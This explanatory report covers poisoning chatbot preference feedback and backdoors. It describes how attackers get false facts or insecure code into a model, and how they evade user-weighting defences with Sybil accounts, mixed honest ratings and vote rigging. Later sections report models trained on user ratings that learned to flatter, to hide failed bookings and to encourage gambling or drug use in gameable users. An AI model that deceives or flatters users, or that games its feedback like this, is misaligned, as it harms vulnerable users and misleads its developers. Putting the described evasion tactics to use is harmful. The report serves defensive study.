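Getting the model to produce the false answer is not hard. According to a conference poster on the same experiments, the attack prompts got OpenAI's GPT-5 to give it 43% of the time. The rates were 68% for Zephyr-7B-beta and 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B, the two smaller models in the study. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this step and did not train it.

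### What the researchers trained

The main results come from training Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, the method for single ratings. The standard experiment used 2,000 training examples, 10% of which were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public research dataset that stood in for ordinary users' ratings. A script assembled the poisoned examples to imitate the records an attacker would leave.

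The attacks had three kinds of target. The first was the model's knowledge of two invented animals. The second was financial news, with four false headlines, including one that reported a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The third was computer code. The attacker tried to make the model write programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which would make the site easier to impersonate.

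This setup favours the attacker because ordinary feedback is unlikely to mention wags, so there are probably no honest ratings to contradict the false ones, as there would be on a popular question.

### Strong effects in multiple-choice tests

The researchers first asked the model, before and after the attack, to choose between a true statement and the false one. Before the attack, it chose the false statement about the invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included an ordinary question about the animal. For the false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%.

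These changes are large, but a model that guessed at random would choose the false statement half the time. The simpler attack about the invented animal moved the model from confidently rejecting the false statement to choosing it about as often as chance. The stronger version and the false news made the model prefer the false statement.

The test also resembles the attack because both give the model a true and a false statement and require it to output one of them. In the attack, the ratings reward it for choosing the false one. Some of the shift in the attacker's favour could come from the model learning which statement to choose when it is given both. A model can learn this without producing the false statement in answer to an open question.

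The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. When the attacker could also write the responses, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test covering many academic subjects, fell from 63.2% before training to 62.9% after. The researchers found that the attack through ratings also had little effect on these scores. A developer who tested a new version only on standard benchmarks would probably not notice either attack.

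### Weak effects in open-ended answers

Most people ask chatbots open questions, so open-ended tests are a better guide to what users would see. Hillel and colleagues asked questions such as "What is a wag?" without offering any answers, and had GPT-4o judge whether the responses contained the false claim or something close to it. They checked a sample of its final verdicts and agreed with every one in the sample.

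Insecure code appeared in up to 60% of responses. Invented facts mostly did not appear, and reached 16% only when the training set had 10,000 examples and half of them were poisoned. To reach that rate, an attacker would need to supply 5,000 ratings, half of all the feedback, which is far more than a few users could supply in a popular product.

The table compares these results for invented facts with the experiment in which the attacker wrote the responses.

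| Who wrote the rated responses | Test | Poisoned examples | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 65% |
| The model | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| The attacker | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 97% |
| The attacker | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 93% |

When the attacker could attach a false answer directly to the ordinary question, 200 examples were enough to make the model give that answer almost every time. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new "facts", contrary to the view that it mainly changes style. An ordinary user has a harder task, because they must first use a contrived prompt to get the model to state the false answer, and most of what the model learns from that prompt does not carry over to the plain question.

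For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a lower learning rate and went through the data three times instead of once, because the usual settings risked collapsing the model's output. These changes may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of test.

One possible reason the attack worked so much better with insecure code than with invented facts is that the insecure version differs from a normal program by a single setting, and the model would have written the rest of the answer anyway. To describe a wag as a jungle animal, the model has to produce a whole claim it had no reason to make before. The study tested only one type of coding flaw, so it is too early to say that code is generally easier to corrupt.

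The poster's numbers also differ from the paper's. The poster reports 86.7% for false news in the multiple-choice test, and 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news in open-ended answers at large data volumes. The pattern is the same, but the differences are a reason not to read much into a few percentage points.

### A small effect with DPO

The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* states that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, and that the vulnerability is therefore not specific to one training method. The DPO results only weakly support this claim. The effects were 11% and 5%, far smaller than the main KTO results, although the researchers used the same amount of poisoned data and matched the other settings as closely as they could.

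An effect of this size may still matter for a model with millions of users. But it doesn't show that DPO and KTO are similarly vulnerable, so a developer who uses DPO can't estimate the risk from the KTO figures. The researchers did not try the attack on a system with a separate reward model.

### Does the number of false ratings matter, or their share?

BlenderBot 3's users supplied 94,428 ratings. If an attacker had to supply 10% of the total to corrupt the dataset, they would have needed to add about 10,500 false ratings. If 200 were enough regardless of the dataset's size, one person could have added them in a few days.

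Hillel and colleagues suspect that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. With 10,000 clean examples and one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, or about 100 in total, the attack still succeeded on 73% of multiple-choice questions. The poster also proposes that ordinary feedback can help the model generalise what it learned from the poisoned examples.

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect the number to matter. Suppose training goes through the data once, in batches of B examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Each example affects one update, and its gradient counts for η/B. For n poisoned examples, this gives:

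total push towards the false answer ≈ n × (η / B) × average gradient of a poisoned example

This formula doesn't include the number of clean examples. More clean data means more updates, but updates about cooking or spreadsheets don't necessarily undo what the model learned about wags. The share of clean examples matters when they counteract the hostile ones, as they would if many honest users rated answers to the same question. The formula is only a rough guide, because most training algorithms rescale their updates and the learning rate usually changes during training.

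### Evidence from much larger experiments

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough evidence on this question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Most of their experiments concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents.

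They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents, so it required some minimum number, but that minimum didn't rise with the amount of clean data.

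Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers use feedback. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the request included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That service trains a separate copy for the customer, so the experiment did not affect the model other people used.

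These results support the idea that a large dataset doesn't protect a model just by diluting the poisoned text, but the 250-document figure doesn't apply to user ratings. The attackers in this study wrote the training text themselves, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A user who gives a thumbs-up controls much less. The study also didn't use preference tuning.

The trigger also helps the attacker because it appears in almost no clean text, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the hidden behaviour. An attacker who wants the model to give everyone a false answer to a common question doesn't have this advantage.

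Later training can also weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 updates, and how quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training. Their pretraining attacks also stopped working after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers usually train on feedback after pretraining, so there may be less later training to weaken the effect of false ratings. But if the developer keeps updating the model with new feedback, each honest batch might weaken the false answer.

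### When clean data make a difference

A fixed number of poisoned examples doesn't always have the same effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a poisoned behaviour in which a model replies in German to someone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

This minimum seems to depend on the size of the batches. In batches of 128, adding clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples and an average of 0.48 poisoned ones per batch. Dilution may therefore protect the model only when the number of poisoned examples is below a certain threshold.

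Hillel and colleagues trained in batches of 33. With one poisoned example per 100 clean ones, about one batch in three contained a poisoned example. A company might use much larger batches. According to the formula above, larger batches would reduce the effect of each false rating unless the company also raised the learning rate.

*Homeopathic Learning* also found that clean data can help the attacker. Google's Gemma 3 4B never showed the behaviour when trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples, even with longer training. This somewhat supports the *LLM Hypnosis* poster's suggestion that ordinary data can help a poisoned behaviour generalise. But neither *Homeopathic Learning* nor the study by Souly and colleagues tested thumbs-up ratings of a model's own responses, so it is still largely unknown how the number and share of false ratings interact in that setting.

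### Attackers with more or less control

Before *LLM Hypnosis*, researchers had shown that false feedback could corrupt a model, but usually with a more powerful attacker. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that false preference labels can plant a "universal jailbreak" backdoor, as *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) recounts. When the trigger is present, the model complies with harmful requests in general. They poisoned the reward model's training data.

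Two 2024 studies, *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench*, looked more broadly at poisoned preference data. According to Hillel and colleagues, such attacks typically assume that the attacker controls both the prompt and the response. *PoisonBench* included DPO and again found that attacks were feasible. Souly and colleagues note that this earlier research often reported the share of poisoned data without examining how attack success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned examples.

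An attacker with access to the responses might be a dishonest contractor or someone who contributes to a public dataset. Both are serious risks for developers who buy or download training data, but a chatbot user who can only tap a feedback icon doesn't have that access. Without it, the attacker's figure in the table above drops from 93% to 16%.

Other papers study attackers with less control. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who can reverse preference labels but can't change the prompt or the two responses. It calls such a malicious annotator arguably the most realistic case. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also limits the attacker to reversing labels, in a fixed dataset, and notes that the effect on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict.

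Paid annotators usually judge whatever the developer gives them, so it is sensible to assume that they don't choose what they rate. For a chatbot's users, that assumption leaves out their main advantage, which is that they can choose the subject and keep trying until the model produces something they want to reward.

### From the laboratory to a product

Hillel and colleagues tested training on models with 7 billion weights, which are small compared with the leading commercial ones. The pretraining results of Souly and colleagues give no reason to think that size alone would make a larger model safer. But a larger model may know more about a real subject, and neither study shows how hard it would be to override that knowledge with ratings.

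A commercial developer may also not train directly on raw ratings. It can sample them, limit how many it takes from one account, discard strange prompts, or use the ratings only to find topics that need work. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies disclose little about how they use ratings and may already have filters that block the attack. They informed major providers of the vulnerability but did not try to change a public chatbot.

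*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) discusses Tay as a case of data poisoning but does not show that trolls changed Tay's weights, so it does not confirm that such an attack has worked outside a laboratory.

The attack also leaves a conspicuous record. One person would have submitted 200 ratings, about as many as 400 average BlenderBot 3 conversations produce, and all of them would favour the same claim. A developer who linked ratings to accounts would have plenty of evidence of this, unless the attacker used many accounts or mixed in honest ratings.

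## Would user weighting stop a manipulator who adapts to it?

An attacker who knew that the developer was weighting users could mix in honest ratings, spread the false ones over many accounts rather than submit 200 for one claim from one account, and choose lies that the developer's reference model can't detect.

No published study appears to have tested whether user weighting protects a generative dialogue model from poisoned feedback. Hillel and colleagues poisoned such models but tested no defence. Ju and colleagues tested defences, but only on a small classifier and against trolls who never change tactics. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who adapt during training, but its experiment on human feedback trains only a simple reward model. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it suggests that user weighting would make a patient attacker work harder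 without stopping them.

### Lying about one subject only

An attacker can stay under the limit set by per-user removal by rating honestly on everything except the target.

Suppose a developer drops every account where more than 30% of the labels look wrong. Each account gives ten labels, and every false label looks wrong, as does one in ten honest labels. A manipulator who gave two false labels and eight honest ones from each account would average 2.8 suspicious labels per account, which is under the limit of three. Giving 100 false labels this way would take 50 accounts.

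In about 19% of these accounts, two or more honest labels would also look wrong by chance, and the developer would drop the account. The attacker would therefore need slightly more accounts, about 62, for 100 false labels to survive on average. Submitting three false labels per account would not help, because fewer than half of the accounts would survive.

The attacker could also use one account with a long record, since the rule limits the share of suspicious labels, not their number. An account with 500 honest labels and 100 false ones would have about 150 that look wrong, or 25%. With so many labels, the account would almost certainly pass. A developer can prevent this by capping how many labels count from each account.

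Per-user+example removal is harder to evade because it also deletes individual labels that conflict with the reference model. If all 100 lies conflict with that model, the method deletes all 100 even if the accounts have good records, so the attacker needs lies that look plausible.

Soft PURR falls between the two. If a and the threshold are again 0.5, and a user gives eight honest labels with an f of 0.9, two false labels from that user would be kept if each had an f of 0.2, but removed if each had an f of 0.1. The scheme therefore limits how implausible a lie can be without being removed. This helps against false claims about Paris, but a reference model trained on no data about wags is unlikely to rate the claim that a wag lives in the jungle as implausible.

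### Many accounts, one person

Sybil accounts look independent but belong to one person or group. They weaken any scheme that scores accounts, because the attacker can divide the suspicious behaviour among them and replace any that the developer drops.

Early on, Gmail faced spammers who adapted to its defenses. Google required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. According to Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, spammers still created thousands of accounts by sending the puzzles to people. Some of these people were paid, and others thought they were unlocking a website.

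If ratings from new accounts count in full, an attacker can use each account briefly and then abandon it. But a developer who gives these ratings little weight also loses most of the honest feedback, because most users rate so rarely that they never build up a record.

Sybil accounts can also support one another's ratings when a scheme compares raters. Suppose five accounts rate the same answer under Dawid and Skene's method, and each has an estimated accuracy of 90%. Two honest users call the answer bad, and three Sybil accounts falsely call it good. If good and bad answers are equally common, the method gives "good" a probability of 90%. It then counts 0.9 of a mistake against each honest user, which lowers their estimated accuracy. This could happen on a website where several people rate the same text, but it would be much less common in private chats.

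### A reference model that learned the same lie

Ju and colleagues' schemes use folds so that the reference model doesn't train on the label it is checking, but it can still train on other labels from the same attacker. If an attacker's 100 false labels are spread evenly across five folds, the model that checks the 20 in one fold has trained on about 80 others.

A developer could put all of a user's labels in the same fold, so that no account helps train the model that checks its labels. Sybil accounts would get around this, because accounts in one fold would still help train the model that checks accounts in another. If nobody else had labelled answers on the subject, the lie would look like the accepted answer. Something similar may have happened with the gaslight trolls, whose labels defeated every user-based method.

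The obvious remedy is a reference model that the attacker can't influence, such as one trained only on labels from vetted annotators. Using an earlier version of the dialogue model costs less, but that version may already have learned a lie from a previous round of feedback. Neither model would contain information about events after its training, so if an attacker rewards the claim that share prices fell 9% this morning, neither could be used to check it.

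### Rigged votes on a leaderboard

Researchers have measured adaptive manipulation most closely on Chatbot Arena, where users send a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models, with the same formula that developers use to train reward models on pairs of responses.

An attacker who wants to promote a particular model first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did this with a classifier that mainly counts words (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). The classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most of the models they tested when the prompts were well chosen. They then used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes for the target model whenever it appears.

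| Change in the simulated ranking | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the target rarely appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use the other prompts. Scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can still help the target, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. In an idealised test where the attacker always knew which models had answered, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own matches.

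Both groups tested defences that resemble user weighting. One defence compares each account's votes with those of ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that it caught attackers who voted at random in matches without the target, but an attacker could easily avoid it by following the public ranking in those matches. In Min and colleagues' test, an attacker who made about 20% of their votes normal cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the improvement in rank.

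Another defence discards any vote that strongly contradicts the models' past results, regardless of which account cast it, much as per-example removal does. Min and colleagues' strategies still gained six or seven places at the defence's strictest setting, compared with nine or ten at the loosest. The researchers also tried suspending accounts that kept repeating the same vote. This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, but such an attacker could vote randomly instead.

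Huang, Nasr and colleagues had more success when they added random errors to the published ranking. An attacker who copied the altered ranking then stood out from honest voters. Larger errors caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate. A chatbot developer doesn't have to publish anything comparable, but this is only a small advantage because a manipulator can look normal by rating other answers honestly.

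An attacker may not need to lie. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took real votes from languages in which the model being promoted did well and added them to a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The added votes were copies of genuine preferences, so a check for false labels would not have caught them. Someone could try the same with a dialogue model by giving sincere ratings only to answers that favour one political view. Nobody seems to have measured how well that would work.

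### How far the leaderboard results apply

All of these attacks were simulations, and Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts. A leaderboard also differs from a dialogue model in ways that can help either the manipulator or the defender.

Honest votes make a leaderboard's scores harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Developers can't count on the same protection in dialogue training, because most honest feedback is about subjects other than the one the attacker targets.

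The chatbot attacker also needs fewer prompts than the leaderboard attacker. On the leaderboard, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place took about 66 prompts per vote. If the chatbot attacker's prompts succeeded 43% of the time, as Hillel and colleagues' did on GPT-5, the attacker would need only two or three per false rating. A daily limit on prompts would therefore slow the leaderboard attacker much more than the chatbot attacker.

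On the other hand, a leaderboard vote changes a score directly, while a false rating has to change what a model writes, and Hillel and colleagues seldom managed that with invented facts. Leaderboard attackers can also watch the ranking and adjust their tactics, whereas someone attacking a chatbot may have to wait for a new version to see any effect and still not know whether the developer dropped their accounts.

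### Spammers who voted for their own spam

Spammers have tried to manipulate Gmail's spam filter, which Google improves using reports from people who mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate.

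Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part or how far the filter moved. The attacks therefore show that people will organise false feedback when they stand to gain, but not that the feedback works. His first recommendation is to stop any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A developer can cap each user's contribution or give less weight to each further report from the same user. Unlike per-user removal, this does not require judging who is lying.

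Spam is in some ways an easier problem than dialogue. A spam campaign sends similar messages to many people, so Google can compare one recipient's report with others'. It can also use information about the sender, such as their internet address and past behaviour. An answer in a private chat usually has one reader and no outside sender. A spam filter also only has to sort messages, while a dialogue model can give a false answer in many ways.

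### What theory guarantees

Some theorists have tried to limit the damage from false feedback without identifying the people who gave it. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who reads the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of its comparisons. The attacker can alter people's choices, the responses, or both. To learn a reward model from what remains, the developer repeats two steps:

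1. Set aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit the current reward model worst.
2. Fit the reward model again to the rest.

The procedure stops when the fit hardly improves. More general versions of the method then train the policy (here, the dialogue model) cautiously, allowing for several reward models that could explain the data.

Mandal and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse the result can be than the best possible policy. One of these limits is proportional to:

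H² × d^(3/2) × √ε

Here H is the number of steps in an interaction and d is the number of features the reward model uses to describe it. Reducing the corrupted share ε from 4% to 1% halves this limit. If the data cover the possible interactions more evenly, the limit falls almost in proportion to ε. Under a weaker condition and with little corruption, the limit depends on the fourth root of ε, so the same reduction lowers it by about 29%.

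The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can supply a value for ε. Neither assumption is realistic for a large chatbot. With anonymous accounts, nobody knows what share of the feedback is false, and new Sybil accounts can increase it. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With 1,000 features, the factor d^(3/2) alone is about 32,000.

Even a tight limit would not rule out a targeted lie, because the limit applies to average performance. If one question in a million is about wags, a model that always answers it wrongly can still be almost perfect on average. Trimming may miss the lie too, since the reward model can fit 100 false ratings well if they agree with one another and contradict nothing else.

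Another approach is to remove the incentive to lie. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods lack this property. For one of these methods, the paper constructs a case in which a single dishonest labeller makes the trained model almost worthless to the group. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

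They also prove that full protection limits how much benefit a method can guarantee. With k labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, which is a tenth for ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. In the worst case, a strategyproof method has to follow one fixed person's wishes or choose between two fixed options, and either can be bad for almost everyone.

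Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. They estimate each labeller's preferences separately and take the median weight for each feature. Suppose four labellers give politeness weights of −1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and a fifth, a manipulator, claims 10. The average is 1.92, but the median is 0.2. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

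The labeller's gain from lying is then at most roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons that person labels. With 100 features, √(d/n) is about 3.2 after ten comparisons and 0.1 after 10,000. The guarantee also requires that each person's comparisons cover the range of possible answers and that the model can adjust each feature independently.

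Ordinary chatbot users don't give nearly enough ratings for this. The theory also assumes a fixed group of labellers who judge examples chosen for them, but chatbot users choose their own prompts and can open new accounts. If the manipulator in the politeness example opens four more accounts and claims 10 from each, they control five of the nine accounts, and the median becomes 10.

Even a strategyproof method is vulnerable to malice, because a person who really wants the model to spread a lie can report that preference truthfully, and the method will count it. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analyses these attacks from the attacker's side, concludes that robustness still lacks a strong theoretical foundation.

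### Raising the attacker's price

A defence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that almost nothing can stop an attacker who can afford to hire many real people, and instead try to make the attack more expensive. They estimate the cost as:

(accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of recognising the target

Without other defences, their leaderboard attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier that recognises the target. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would need a new classifier each time. Neither classifier cost applies to feedback poisoning, because the attacker can see whether an answer contains the lie. The attacker can also easily reword the prompt. Hillel and colleagues found that several wordings of their coin-flip prompt worked at least as well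 as one.

Account checks and rate limits do apply to a manipulator who adapts. In the earlier illustration, the attacker needed 62 accounts and 620 ratings. At an invented price of $1 each, the accounts would cost $62, or $620 if phone verification raised the price to $10. The attacker would also have to send about 800 prompts, because some would fail to produce the false answer. At one prompt a minute, that would take about 13 hours.

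User weighting would probably deter someone who wants to vandalise a chatbot for fun, but not someone who could profit from false financial news. Attackers can also buy accounts and internet addresses. Bursztein describes busy black markets in both, and says that the widespread use of rate limits helped to create them.

The developer could require more work from each account before counting its ratings. Suppose an account's ratings count only after it has given 50 that look honest, and it can then give only one rating on any given subject. Getting 100 false ratings on one subject into the data would require 100 accounts and 5,000 honest-looking ratings, or more than 80 hours of work at one a minute. But at BlenderBot 3's average of half a rating per conversation, an honest user would need about 100 conversations to qualify, so the rule would exclude most of the people whose feedback the developer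 wanted. Requiring a login also has a drawback, because Huang, Nasr and colleagues expect some people to behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

The price of accounts doesn't deter a crowd of real people. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores, according to Bursztein. Each member of such a group can use their own account and give only a few false ratings, so neither verification nor a cap would do much to stop them.

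Labels from trusted annotators can help even against a manipulator who adapts, because the developer can compare users' feedback with them. They are most useful on common questions, where a lie would reach the most people and annotators are most likely to have supplied the right answer. A new event or an obscure product may have no trusted labels, and a careful attacker would look for such topics.

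## Can sincere feedback teach a model harmful behaviour?

When users sincerely like harmful answers, their ratings can make a model worse without anyone intending it. Unlike attackers, these users do not have to make false ratings look honest. Sincere ratings seem to have been at least part of the problem with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT and withdrew within days in April 2025.

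### The GPT-4o update

The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

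OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The developers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

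A modest change in the weight given to ratings can reverse which answer the training favours. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while the ratings signal scores them 0.50 and 0.95. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.680 to 0.635. At 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.66, although its primary score is still lower. OpenAI's statement does not give the real weights, so outsiders can't work out how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

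Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use prepared sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares the results, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

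These A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test. If users reward flattery, the training and the test will both favour it, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to rely more on hands-on testing, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

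OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company has "changed how we use feedback", but doesn't explain how. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits reflect a longer period of use than a thumbs-up does, but people might also return because they like being flattered.

### Training on users who reward the wrong thing

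Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what ratings can do when they are the only reward. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the user and scores each reply from 1 to 10.
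3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest scores become liked examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest become disliked ones.
4. KTO, the method for single ratings, trains the model on these examples, and the new version starts the next round.

Each training round uses replies from the latest model. If a slightly harmful reply gets a high score, similar replies become more common, and the next round may produce a more harmful one that scores even higher.

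The researchers built four kinds of conversation, which they call environments, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Environment | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | Encourage the user and leave out the risks |
| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
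| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction considers selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praises the plan and tells her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

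Before training, the model behaved well apart from some action-advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

In these first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning the model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means such as flattery or deception. This is realistic for failed bookings, since no user could see the error, but many people who ask a therapy chatbot for help don't want it to encourage an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of gameable users, who rewarded validation, and other users, who rewarded advice to resist the temptation.

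Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It could distinguish the groups because each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

This ability to distinguish users is essential to the result. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by G points and lowers anyone else's by L. If the model had to treat all users alike, encouragement would increase the average rating only if:

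0.02 × G > 0.98 × L

G would have to be more than 49 times L. A model that recognises gameable users avoids this trade-off, because it can gain the extra G from them without losing L with the others.

How the researchers selected examples may also have given the 2% more influence. They trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring sixteenths of conversations (6.25% each). If all the gameable users' conversations fell into one of these groups, they would make up 32% of it. Something similar could happen in a real product, where most conversations get no rating and people with strong reactions may be more likely to give one.

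Williams and colleagues then varied the clues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" in those notes had made it more careful. In another version, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It often guessed wrong. Its behaviour was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

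### When the users' wishes are hidden

A model that can't tell which users want validation may validate everyone more. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, where they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from zero to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are to blame. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

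The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. This share rose by three to four percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and did not change when there were none. Posters who explicitly asked the model to tell them if they were wrong fared only slightly better, with a rise of 11 points compared with 13 for those who did not ask.

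The models could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who were not, at least as well as before, but they had become more likely to endorse both. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, the result resembled the targeting in therapy-talk. When people asked for validation, the model endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter with most others.

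The two studies suggest that what a model knows about its users affects who gets the bad advice. Zhang and colleagues did not test a 2% share of validation-seekers, but if their trend held there, hiding users' wishes from the model would raise the figure for at-fault posters by less than one point. When the model could see clues about its users, the same share led to severe harm for a few people in therapy-talk. A chatbot's memory can supply such clues.

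### Why averages and standard tests can miss it

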